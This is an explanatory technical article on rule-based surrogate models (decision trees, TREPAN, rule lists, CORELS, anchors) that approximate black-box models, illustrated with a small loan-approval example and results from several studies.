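# Rule-based surrogate explanations of black-box models and their relation to mechanistic explanation

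## Black boxes, surrogate models and if-then rules

Rule-based surrogates are used to describe what a trained model (a program that has learned its settings from examples) does with each input. An analyst collects the model's outputs, fits a short set of if-then rules or a decision tree to them, and reads the rules in place of the model. Mechanistic explanation, by contrast, is an attempt to identify the internal parts and steps that produce an output.

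*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) extracts rules from the responses of large language models. Its stated goal is to find what triggers a behaviour, "not to identify weight-level mechanisms" (weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) instead divides understanding into mechanistic ("How does something work?") and functional ("What is its purpose?"). A model's behaviour is neither its mechanism nor its purpose. For example, a loan model's purpose may be to limit losses, while its behaviour is the complete record of whom it approves and refuses.

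### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Lending is a common example in this literature. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, remark that probably nobody asks for a detailed explanation of an approved loan, whereas a rejected applicant would find the reasons helpful. The toy model used here takes three yes/no inputs, which record whether the applicant has a high income (A), other debt (B) and a permanent job (C). It approves the loan when A is true and either B is false or C is true, so three of the eight possible combinations of inputs lead to approval.

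| A: high income | B: other debt | C: permanent job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Three lines reproduce the whole table:

1. If not A, refuse.
2. Else if B and not C, refuse.
3. Else approve.

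An exact description of this kind always exists when the inputs and outputs are discrete. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that such a network has only finitely many possible inputs, so a finite set of if-then rules can cover them all. But an exact description can be too large to read. Thirty yes/no inputs already make more than a billion rows. The number of candidate rules grows even faster, because for each input a rule can require it to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3ⁿ combinations of conditions for n inputs (27 for the loan model). For most models of practical interest, a readable set of rules will therefore be an approximation.

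### Black boxes and surrogates

A black box is a model that people study only through its inputs and outputs, because its internals are secret, unreadable or simply ignored. A lender's scoring program, for example, is a black box to an applicant who sees only its refusal. Secrecy is common in medicine, where commercial models are often available only through an interface that returns predictions (Liu and Yang, 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). Neural networks are usually black boxes because they are unreadable. They pass numbers through layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs. Even the networks of the 1990s typically had hundreds or thousands of weights, and Craven adds that a feature that means something to a person often corresponds to a pattern across many units.

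Analysts sometimes treat a model as a black box even when they have access to its internals. Liu and Yang had the language model GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 clinical models from queries alone, and repeated the exercise on two of the neural networks with their weights available. The weights made little difference to the fit. On average, the surrogates captured 95.1% of the variation in those networks' scores with the weights and 94.7% without them.

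A surrogate is a simpler model trained on another model's predictions and read in its place. For example, a loan officer might read a three-line rule list to understand a neural network's decisions. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods for interpreting random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Several of these methods use what the paper calls oracle coaching, in which the analyst trains a readable model on the forest's predictions instead of on observed outcomes. For reference, the comparison also includes a tree trained on the observed outcomes. In lending, a tree trained on a loan model's approvals describes that model, including its mistakes, whereas a tree trained on repayment records describes borrowers.

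A surrogate can be an equation instead of a set of rules. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three older language models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients and fitted a regression equation to the replies. The equation for GPT-4 contained a factor of 1.153 for Black patients, so its estimates for them were about 15% higher than for otherwise identical white patients. Medicine has abandoned that adjustment as scientifically unfounded. The surrogate thus gave useful information about GPT-4's behaviour without any examination of the model's internals. But equations can become unwieldy. The surrogates in Liu and Yang's audit had a median of 128 terms, which improved their fit but made them harder to read.

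### Rules, lists, sets and trees

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output", for example "if the applicant's income is not high, refuse". For numerical inputs, the conditions are thresholds, such as "income at most 30,000". *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists other forms, including the M-of-N rule, which applies when at least m of n conditions hold. An example is "approve if at least two of these hold: high income, no other debt, permanent job". This rule matches the loan model on seven of the eight rows. It fails on the applicant with a low income, no other debt and a permanent job, whom the model refuses.

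A rule list puts rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose conditions hold gives the output; the three lines under the table are one. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the form and defined it as a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a condition, each v is an output of 0 or 1, and the last condition is always true. The output for an input x is vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ(x) holds. Writing 1 for approve, ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the loan list is

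(¬A, 0), (B ∧ ¬C, 0), (true, 1).

Rivest suggests thinking of such a list as a general pattern with its exceptions placed first. The loan model approves everyone except people without a high income and people who have other debt and no permanent job. The order matters because the list would approve everybody if its last line were moved to the top.

A rule set has no order, and several of its rules may apply to the same input. A rule set for the loan model could consist of "if A and not B, approve" and "if A and C, approve", with refusal when neither applies. An applicant with a high income, no debt and a permanent job satisfies both rules. This overlap is harmless because both rules give the same output. When rules conflict, a rule set needs a further convention, such as a vote.

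A decision tree tests one condition at each branching point and gives an output at the end of each path. For example, one tree first checks whether an applicant has a high income and refuses those who don't. It then checks the rest for other debt and approves those who have none. Applicants with other debt are approved if they have a permanent job and refused if they don't. Each path from top to bottom is a rule, so this tree is equivalent to four rules that never overlap.

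All of these except the M-of-N rule describe the loan model perfectly, and so do others. For example, the list "if not A, refuse; else if not B, approve; else if C, approve; else refuse" gets every row right with only one condition per line. An analyst who extracts rules therefore chooses a format as well as finding a pattern.

A mechanism consists of a system's parts, their activities and their organisation, which together produce the system's behaviour. One possible mechanism for the loan model is a single unit that adds 2 for a high income, subtracts 1 for other debt, adds 1 for a permanent job, and approves the loan when the total is at least 2.

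Surrogates differ from models that are rules from the start. Some algorithms learn a rule list or a tree directly from data, and that list or tree makes the decisions. Burkart and Huber accordingly treat interpretable models and surrogate fitting as separate problems. If the bank runs the three-line list, the list is the model, but if an analyst fits the list to a neural network that the bank runs, the network still makes the decisions and the list may be wrong about some of them. Schwalbe and Finzel cite a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin as an important argument for using inherently interpretable models instead of opaque ones. Whoever builds the model can do this, but an outsider dealing with someone else's black box cannot.

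### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate covers only the inputs close to a particular one. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool for querying decision trees that supports both, with similar procedures for each. For a global surrogate, the analyst trains a tree on the labels that the black box predicts for the data. For a local one, the analyst picks the instance to explain, generates a neighbourhood of similar instances, has the black box label them, and trains the tree on those. The local explanations hold only for the chosen instance.

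A neighbourhood for the refused applicant with a high income, other debt and no permanent job could consist of this applicant and the three who differ from them in one answer. Lowering the income leaves the refusal in place, but removing the debt or adding a permanent job turns it into an approval. The rule "if B and not C, refuse; else approve" fits all four cases, and it is probably what the applicant wants to hear, since it names the two changes that would help. Because the rule leaves out income, it would approve three low-income applicants whom the model refuses, so it is wrong on three of the eight rows in the full table.

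Some methods build the global description out of local ones. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) generate local rules for the individual verdicts of language models that grade texts, then cluster, summarise and verify these rules to condense them into one global policy.

### Black-box and internal extraction

Rules can also come from inside a network. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the taxonomy that later surveys mostly follow. El Mekkaoui and colleagues summarise its five dimensions as the form of the rules, the use a method makes of the network's internals, its portability between networks, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation needed to extract them. The second dimension has stayed in use longest, and it divides methods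 into three kinds. "Pedagogical" methods, or black-box extraction, obtain rules from the network's outputs alone. "Decompositional" methods, or internal extraction, obtain rules from its weights and activations (the values its units take for a given input). "Eclectic" methods examine the units but write rules that run straight from inputs to outputs.

The single-unit version of the loan model illustrates the difference between black-box and internal extraction. Black-box extraction runs the model on the eight applicants and looks for rules that fit the outputs. Internal extraction derives the rules from the three weights and the threshold, without running the model on any applicants. A high income contributes 2, which reaches the threshold, and only debt can lower the total, so "if A and not B, approve" holds whatever the value of C. A high income and a permanent job together contribute 3,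 and debt subtracts at most 1, so "if A and C, approve" also holds. Without a high income, the total never exceeds 1, so the application is rejected. The result is the same rule set given earlier.

The work becomes harder with more layers. The analyst writes rules for each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) in terms of the units that feed it, then combines them into rules for the whole network. These methods usually assume that every unit is roughly on or off, but Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate values. Craven calls rules from inputs to outputs "global" and rules for individual units "local", though a present-day reader may take "local" to mean an explanation of a single applicant's case.

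### From the 1990s to language models

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method for neural networks to 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, and has revived in recent years along with the wider concern for interpretability. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits a 1994 paper by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik with the idea of treating extraction as a learning task, where the goal is to learn the network's own function. Their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* applied this idea in TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying the network. In 2025, Gajcin and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in their work on grading policies, as did Sovrano with RuleSHAP, a method that combines rules with Shapley values (a way of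 dividing credit for an output among the inputs). *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) attaches extracted rules to individual activations inside a language model.

That last step responds to a dispute about what surrogates explain. Craven and Shavlik wanted the users of a learning system to understand "how it arrives at its decisions", so they built a decision tree using only the network's answers. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can make much the same predictions as the original while using a different decision structure. Sovrano and colleagues call most extracted rules "ungrounded", because nothing connects them to the network's internal parts. They also criticise mechanistic interpretability, which traces behaviour to components inside a network. It often depends on hand-crafted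 hypotheses and resource-intensive interventions, they argue, and the circuits it finds do not always yield rules for the model's behaviour as a whole.

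## Fitting a decision tree to a model's answers

A decision tree is one of the easiest surrogates to fit, because an ordinary tree-learning algorithm works unchanged. The analyst only has to replace the true outcomes in the data with the black box's outputs. *ReasonX* fits such a tree in a few lines of code, one of which limits it to three levels of tests.

### Growing a tree from model outputs

The analyst collects a set of inputs, often the model's training data, and records the model's output for each. The decision tree algorithm then splits the inputs into two groups using the condition that best separates their outputs, and repeats this within each group.

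To compare conditions, a tree-fitting algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group's outputs are. A common one is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group with output k. It is 0 when the whole group has the same output and 0.5 when the group is split evenly between two outputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues fit one of their surrogates with CART, an algorithm from 1984 that chooses the split with the largest gain. The gain is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size.

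The loan model approves three of the eight applicants, so the impurity starts at 1 − (3/8)² − (5/8)² = 0.469. The possible first splits compare as follows:

| First split | Impurity where the answer is no | Impurity where the answer is yes | Weighted average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high income | 0 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| B: other debt | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.031 |
| C: permanent job | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.031 |

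Splitting by income lowers impurity far more than splitting by debt or job. The model refuses all four applicants without a high income, so that branch needs no further splits. It approves three of the four with a high income. Splitting this group by either debt or job lowers its impurity from 0.375 to 0.25, so the algorithm has to break a tie. If it splits by debt, a final split by job completes the tree given earlier.

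The tree stops growing when every group has a single output, when a further split would leave too few examples in a group, or when the tree reaches a size limit. Many algorithms deliberately grow too large a tree and then prune it, which means removing splits that contribute little. Craven's argument for this is that a split may achieve nothing by itself but make a later split useful. In the loan example, the split by income classifies seven of the eight applicants correctly. Adding the split by debt corrects no errors, because of the two applicants with a high income and other debt, one was approved and one was refused. The third split makes all eight correct, but an algorithm that stopped as soon as a split corrected no errors would never reach it.

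The labels are the model's outputs, right or wrong, so an applicant the model refuses is labelled "refuse" even if the bank's records show that the applicant repaid a loan. An analyst can easily get these labels, even for invented cases or cases whose true outcome is unknown, such as DNA that biologists have not yet characterised (Craven's example).

But a tree fitted to the model's labels does not always match the model more closely than one fitted to the observed outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted the same kind of tree to a random forest's predictions and to the observed outcomes. In one simulation, where the task was to read noisy digits and there were only 200 training examples, the tree fitted to the outcomes agreed with the forest more closely.

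CART is greedy, taking the best split at each point without looking ahead. Finding the best tree overall is NP-complete, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Exact algorithms have become practical for some problems, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that they can also produce surrogates if the analyst replaces the true labels with the black box's outputs. The same survey cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who compile a random forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs, a method that requires access to the forest's trees.

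The split criterion also matters. *ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a model's predictions shift between two data sets. Trees grown by Gini impurity often left too much of the shift unexplained to be useful. A criterion designed to explain the shift did better at every tree size, moderately on a credit data set and by a large margin on a diabetes data set.

### TREPAN

In ordinary tree learning, each split divides the data, so the lower parts of the tree rest on very few examples. A surrogate can avoid this problem because the model can label any new input. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, generates more examples wherever it needs them and uses the network as an oracle to label them.

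TREPAN first labels the training examples with the network's outputs and places them all in a single leaf. It then repeatedly chooses a leaf to expand. Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next, but TREPAN is best-first: it expands the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree. After the loan tree's first split, the low-income leaf scores 0.5 × 0 = 0, and the high-income leaf scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. TREPAN therefore expands the high-income leaf. The order matters because a faithful tree may be too large to read, and a user who cuts growth short should already have the most valuable splits.

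If a leaf has too few examples, TREPAN generates more before choosing a split, each satisfying every condition on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf. For the leaf "high income, other debt", it would fix those two answers and draw the third at random, according to how common permanent jobs are in the training data. Craven preferred this to sampling all possible inputs equally, because the tree should be most faithful where real cases occur. However, drawing each feature separately ignores connections between them, such as a tendency for people with permanent jobs to have high incomes. Craven's 1996 version partly corrects for this by re-estimating the frequencies at lower nodes when they differ significantly from those higher up.

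A split can be an m-of-n test, which passes when at least m of its n conditions hold. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. Among high-income applicants, it might start with "no other debt". Adding "permanent job" and keeping m at one gives a test that passes applicants who meet at least one of the two conditions. This separates approvals from refusals perfectly, so the loan tree needs two tests instead of three.

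TREPAN makes a node a final leaf once the examples there show, at a chosen confidence level, that nearly all inputs reaching it have the same output. Craven derives that this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε examples, all with the same output, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the confidence level. Tolerating 5% exceptions at 95% confidence requires 52 examples.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence (promoters and protein-coding regions), and inferring the party of US Congress members from their votes. The data sets had 13 to 64 features and 303 to 20,000 examples. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard tree learner, directly on the original labels.

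| Problem | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: TREPAN | Fidelity: TREPAN | Internal nodes: C4.5 | Internal nodes: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

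The trees extracted from the networks predicted the true outcomes better than the trees learned from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. The extracted trees also had fewer internal nodes, but this somewhat understates their size because one m-of-n test can contain many conditions. TREPAN's promoter trees contained about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2).

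Craven's thesis extended the tests to six problems, using at least 10,000 examples to choose each split and allowing each tree up to 31 internal nodes. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. One black box was an ensemble of twenty networks that diagnosed faults in telephone lines, with nearly 11,000 parameters on average, and the trees agreed with it on 89.3% of test cases. In predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, a conventional learner with m-of-n tests was more accurate than TREPAN. Craven attributes this largely to the limit on tree size.

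These results are thirty years old and concern small networks. In their survey of combinations of neural networks and trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) judge that ordinary trees lack the expressive power to approximate modern deep networks. Trees also need tabular inputs or hand-designed features. Several successors to TREPAN still query the network but replace the m-of-n tests with ordinary splits.

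### Sampling along each path

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) generates inputs with a more elaborate method. Its algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters, each with a bell curve for every input. The inputs vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters together can capture some relationships between inputs, such as older patients often having higher cholesterol.

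To choose a split at a node, the algorithm draws n new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, and runs the black box on them. With numerical inputs, these conditions set a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ for each input i. The algorithm picks cluster j with a probability proportional to

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where φⱼ is the cluster's overall share, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the centre and spread of its bell curve for input i, and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. The product is the fraction of the cluster that lies within the limits. The algorithm then draws each value from the permitted stretch of its curve, so no draw goes to waste. The "born-again trees" of Breiman and Shang (1996) instead relied on rejection sampling, which draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever falls outside the limits. After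 ten even splits, only about one draw in a thousand would survive.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the tree extracted by this procedure converges to the exact greedy tree T\*, the tree that the algorithm would grow with unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees agree on a fraction of at least 1 − ε of inputs from the fitted distribution.

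This is reassuring about sampling error, but T\* is itself only a greedy tree of limited size and may match the black box poorly. The agreement holds over the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real population. The theorem gives no figure for n and assumes that no two splits ever tie for best. The authors consider ties very unlikely in practice, but the loan model has one if all eight applicants are equally common. After the split by income, debt and job would tie, and the choice between them would be random however many samples the algorithm drew.

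The main experiment used a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, using the records of 578 patients. The forest predicted poorly, with an F₁ score of only 0.24. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged patients who are at risk with the share of at-risk patients who are flagged. The extracted trees matched the forest better than CART and born-again trees did at every size tested. The algorithm also beat CART on every further problem, sometimes narrowly (a fidelity score of 0.970 against 0.967 for a forest diagnosing skin disease) and sometimes clearly (0.900 against 0.818 for one on prostate cancer).

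One branch of the diabetes tree assigned low risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on prevention. The data fitted this account, since among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. The forest had thus learned a pattern that, if used to allocate preventive care, would direct it away from people who might need it.

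The second test case was a controller for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter workshop paper, reduced the controller to a seven-node tree that moves the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. This tree earned a reward of 152.3, against 200 for the controller. The paper also compares 31-node trees built by its own method and by CART. Its own tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states and CART's on 83.8%, but when the trees themselves steered the cart, they earned 190.0 and 35.6 respectively. CART's tree evidently differed from the controller in some states that mattered greatly, which the average agreement did not show.

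Bastani and colleagues, who hold that a sufficiently good tree mirrors the black box's computation, also tested whether people could read their trees. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the diabetes forest using either a 31-node tree or a rule list. The students did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. They had particular trouble with the order of the rules. When a question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list applied to certain patients, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. For cart-pole, the researchers compared the tree with an unordered rule set and found no significant difference. Students of machine learning are a favourable audience, so the results are weak evidence of how loan officers or patients would do.

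### Small changes, different trees

The tie in the loan example shows how easily a tree can change. Suppose the sample contains a second applicant with a high income, no debt and no permanent job. Splitting the high-income group by debt now leaves an impurity of 0.2 and splitting it by job leaves 0.267, so debt comes next. If the extra applicant instead has a high income, other debt and a permanent job, the two figures swap, so job comes next. The complete trees give the same eight outputs, but with a limit of two splits, the first leaves out jobs and the second leaves out debt.

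Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees for the diabetes task and counted how often corresponding nodes had exactly the same test. The average was 52% with 2,000 samples per node and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the averages were 22% and 25%.

Correlated inputs make matters worse, since several of them can serve almost equally well at the same point in the tree. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of unemployment among men, women and young people. A surrogate may pick one of these arbitrarily, and the reader may conclude that the others play no part. The paper proposes a variant of TREPAN that sorts the inputs into groups and builds each test from a single group. It tries the variant on a random forest that predicted the direction of US unemployment from 134 economic indicators. With three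 conditions per test, the variant agreed with the forest on 76% of cases and TREPAN agreed with it on 72%, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was more faithful.

A feature's absence from a tree is weak evidence that the model ignores it. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the inputs, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. The other three forests also gave different predictions for male and female students, by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20, but the effect was too small for gender to appear in their trees.

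### Smooth functions and trees with equations in the leaves

An ordinary tree gives one fixed output per leaf, which suits yes/no decisions better than scores. The single-unit version of the loan model computes a total before it decides. A tree needs four leaves to reproduce the decision but eight to reproduce the total, because changing any one answer always changes the total. In general, a tree needs 2ⁿ leaves to reproduce a sum in which n yes/no inputs each have some effect. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 leaves, whereas an equation needs only ten weights and a constant.

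Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove a related result in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*. When the true function is a sum of smooth effects of a few inputs, a large class of algorithms that learn trees from data must have a much higher error than the best possible method. Querying the black box more often can overcome a shortage of data when fitting a surrogate, but it doesn't make the tree easier to read, because a closer fit to a smooth function still takes more leaves.

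Model-based trees place an equation in each leaf. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for building such trees with linear equations: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. The equations capture the separate effects of the inputs, so the splits can capture interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. SLIM tries every possible split and fits new equations on both sides. The other three use a statistical test to choose the input before looking for a threshold, which avoids a bias towards inputs with many possible thresholds.

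The approach works best when the population falls into distinct subgroups. In one simulation, the output was x₁ − 8x₂, plus 16x₂ when x₃ was 0, plus 8x₂ when x₁ was above average. The slope for x₂ is then −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on the subgroup, so four leaves with one equation each describe the function completely. In the main comparison, SLIM and GUIDE produced four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂, and they produced many more leaves but still fit the function less well.

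Smooth interactions remain difficult for trees to capture. In the function x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the slope for x₂ changes continuously with x₃, and no finite number of splits can reproduce this exactly. SLIM trees with about two leaves explained 96.3% of the variation in the black box's predictions, and reaching 99.1% took about 14 leaves. Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering surrogates other than trees in such cases.

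Trees with equations in their leaves can also be unstable. At one setting, the number of leaves in SLIM's trees for this function ranged from 2 to 14 over a hundred repetitions. To compare trees of equal size, Herbinger and colleagues used the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. The two complete loan trees, with debt or job as the second split, agree on 26 of 28 pairs, or 93%. By this measure, MOB and CTree were on average more stable than SLIM and GUIDE when the function combined subgroups with smooth interactions.

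The broadest recent evidence comes from a 2026 comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues. Among the methods they applied to random forests, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. A single linear equation was among the three best methods on half of them, and they recommend it where it fits about as well, because it is simpler. Their version of SLIM was not available for yes/no and other categorical outcomes. For these, plain CART trees fitted to the forest's predictions did best on the largest data sets.

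SLIM's trees were also small by the study's measure, which counts splits but not the equations in the leaves. With ten inputs, a tree with three splits and four leaves can contain 44 coefficients.

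## Fitting rule lists, rule sets and weighted rules

All the rules in a decision tree share its first test. For example, a tree that first tests income cannot contain the rule "if B and not C, refuse", because every path through it includes income. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) points out that separately generated rules are more flexible but lack a structure that shows how they relate. Methods for fitting such rules differ mainly in whether they optimise one rule at a time, a whole list, a rule for a single input, or the weights in a sum.

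### Sequential covering

Sequential covering builds a rule set one rule at a time. It finds a good rule for one output, sets aside the inputs with that output that the rule covers, and repeats until few or none are left. It then moves on to the next output. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) describes a version in which each rule starts with no conditions. The algorithm repeatedly adds the condition that gives the best rule, then prunes conditions that contribute nothing.

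The objective measures the quality of a single rule. Suppose a rule covers p inputs that have the output it predicts and n that do not, and P inputs in total have that output. The rule's precision is p/(p + n) and its coverage is p/P. Maximising precision alone tends to produce rules that cover few inputs, so many measures combine precision and coverage.

For approvals in the loan model, "if A" has a precision of 3/4, and no other single condition does better than 1/2. Adding either "not B" or "C" raises the precision to 1. If the algorithm adds "not B", the resulting rule, "if A and not B, approve", covers two of the three approvals. The third is an applicant with a high income, other debt and a permanent job, and the algorithm covers this case with "if A and C, approve". For refusals, the same procedure finds "if not A, refuse" and "if B and not C, refuse". Together, the four rules reproduce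 the model.

An applicant with a low income, other debt and no permanent job satisfies both refusal rules. Both predict the output correctly, but one is about income and the other about debt and employment. Kozielski and colleagues developed a variant that uses the black box's ranking of features to choose between such rules. It grows a rule for each training example, first considering conditions on the top-ranked feature, then on the top two, and so on. The ranking can be global, based on how much the model's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled, or specific to each prediction, computed with SHAP.

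They tested the variant on 30 data sets. For each rule, they compared its features with an equal number of the black box's top-ranked features, and divided the number of shared features by the number in either group. With random forests as the black boxes, the global ranking raised the average overlap from 0.18 to 0.68, but it clearly reduced agreement with the forests' predictions. Rankings for individual predictions gave a similar overlap and reduced agreement less. Part of the improvement in overlap comes from using the same ranking to guide the search and score the result, and a misleading ranking will produce misleading rules.

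### Optimising a whole list

Sequential covering never reconsiders a rule, so a poor early choice can make the final set longer or less accurate than necessary. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) instead looks for the best complete list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define its objective as

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK,

where ℓ(d) is the share of examples that the list d gets wrong, K is its number of rules, and λ is the penalty per rule. The default on the last line does not count as a rule. At λ = 0.01, adding a rule costs as much as misclassifying 1% of the examples.

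| List for the loan model | K | Error | R at λ = 0.01 | R at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| If not A, refuse; else approve | 1 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.325 |
| If not A, refuse; else if B and not C, refuse; else approve | 2 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| If not A, refuse; else if not B, approve; else if C, approve; else refuse | 3 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.600 |

The two-rule list scores better than the one-rule list as long as λ is below 0.125, the share of applicants whose predictions the second rule corrects. It also scores better than the perfect three-rule list, because CORELS penalizes the number of rules, not the number of conditions in them. Some readers may still prefer the longer list, which has only one condition per line.

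Checking every list is impractical because 100 candidate conditions give more than nine billion ordered lists of five. CORELS uses branch and bound, which builds lists from the top and abandons a partial list once no continuation can beat the best list found so far. This works because a later rule applies only to inputs that no earlier rule has captured, so it can't correct earlier mistakes. The errors already made, plus λ for each rule so far, are therefore a lower bound on the score of every continuation.

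Suppose λ is 0.01 and the search has found the two-rule list, which scores 0.02. A list that begins "if A, approve" already misclassifies one case in eight, so its score will be at least 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135. CORELS can discard every list that begins this way without examining the rest.

Further bounds narrow the search:

- Extending a list costs at least another λ. In the loan example, any list of two or more rules scores at least 0.02, so none can beat the perfect two-rule list.
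- Each rule in an optimal list must capture at least a share λ of the examples. The rule "if B and not C, refuse" captures one applicant in eight after the income rule, so it can't belong to the optimal list when λ exceeds 0.125.
- If several beginnings contain the same conditions in a different order, they capture the same examples, and CORELS continues only with the most accurate one.

On problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, Angelino and colleagues generally found an optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. One list used three rules about age, sex and prior offences to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring tool.

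Letham, Rudin and colleagues presented Bayesian rule lists in 2015. The method uses a prior distribution that favours short lists with few conditions per rule, and a likelihood that measures how well each list accounts for the labels. It samples lists from the posterior distribution, which is proportional to the product of the two. Each line of the resulting list gives a probability instead of a fixed output. Angelino and colleagues write that Bayesian methods achieve high accuracy at reasonable speed, but without establishing how far the chosen list is from the optimum.

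Both methods were designed to learn from observed outcomes, and their lists become surrogates when the labels come from a model. The error ℓ(d) is then the share of sampled inputs on which the list and the black box disagree. CORELS certifies that no list made from the candidate conditions scores better on that sample, but other lists may score equally well. For example, "if A and not B, approve; else if A and C, approve; else refuse" also scores 0.02. *Fairwashing* (2019) combines CORELS with a procedure for enumerating good lists, from which someone could deliberately pick a misleading one.

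CORELS also requires yes/no features. If an analyst converts incomes into "high" and "not high", two applicants can end up with the same feature values even though the black box classifies them differently, so no list can match the black box on both.

### Anchors

A rule for a single prediction can be accurate even when the whole model is too complicated for a short list. An anchor is a rule that applies to a chosen input and nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define the precision of a rule A for an input x as

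prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0],

where f is the model and z is a random input that satisfies A. The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which they set at 0.95. Among the anchors, the algorithm looks for the one with the greatest support, because it tells the reader about the most inputs.

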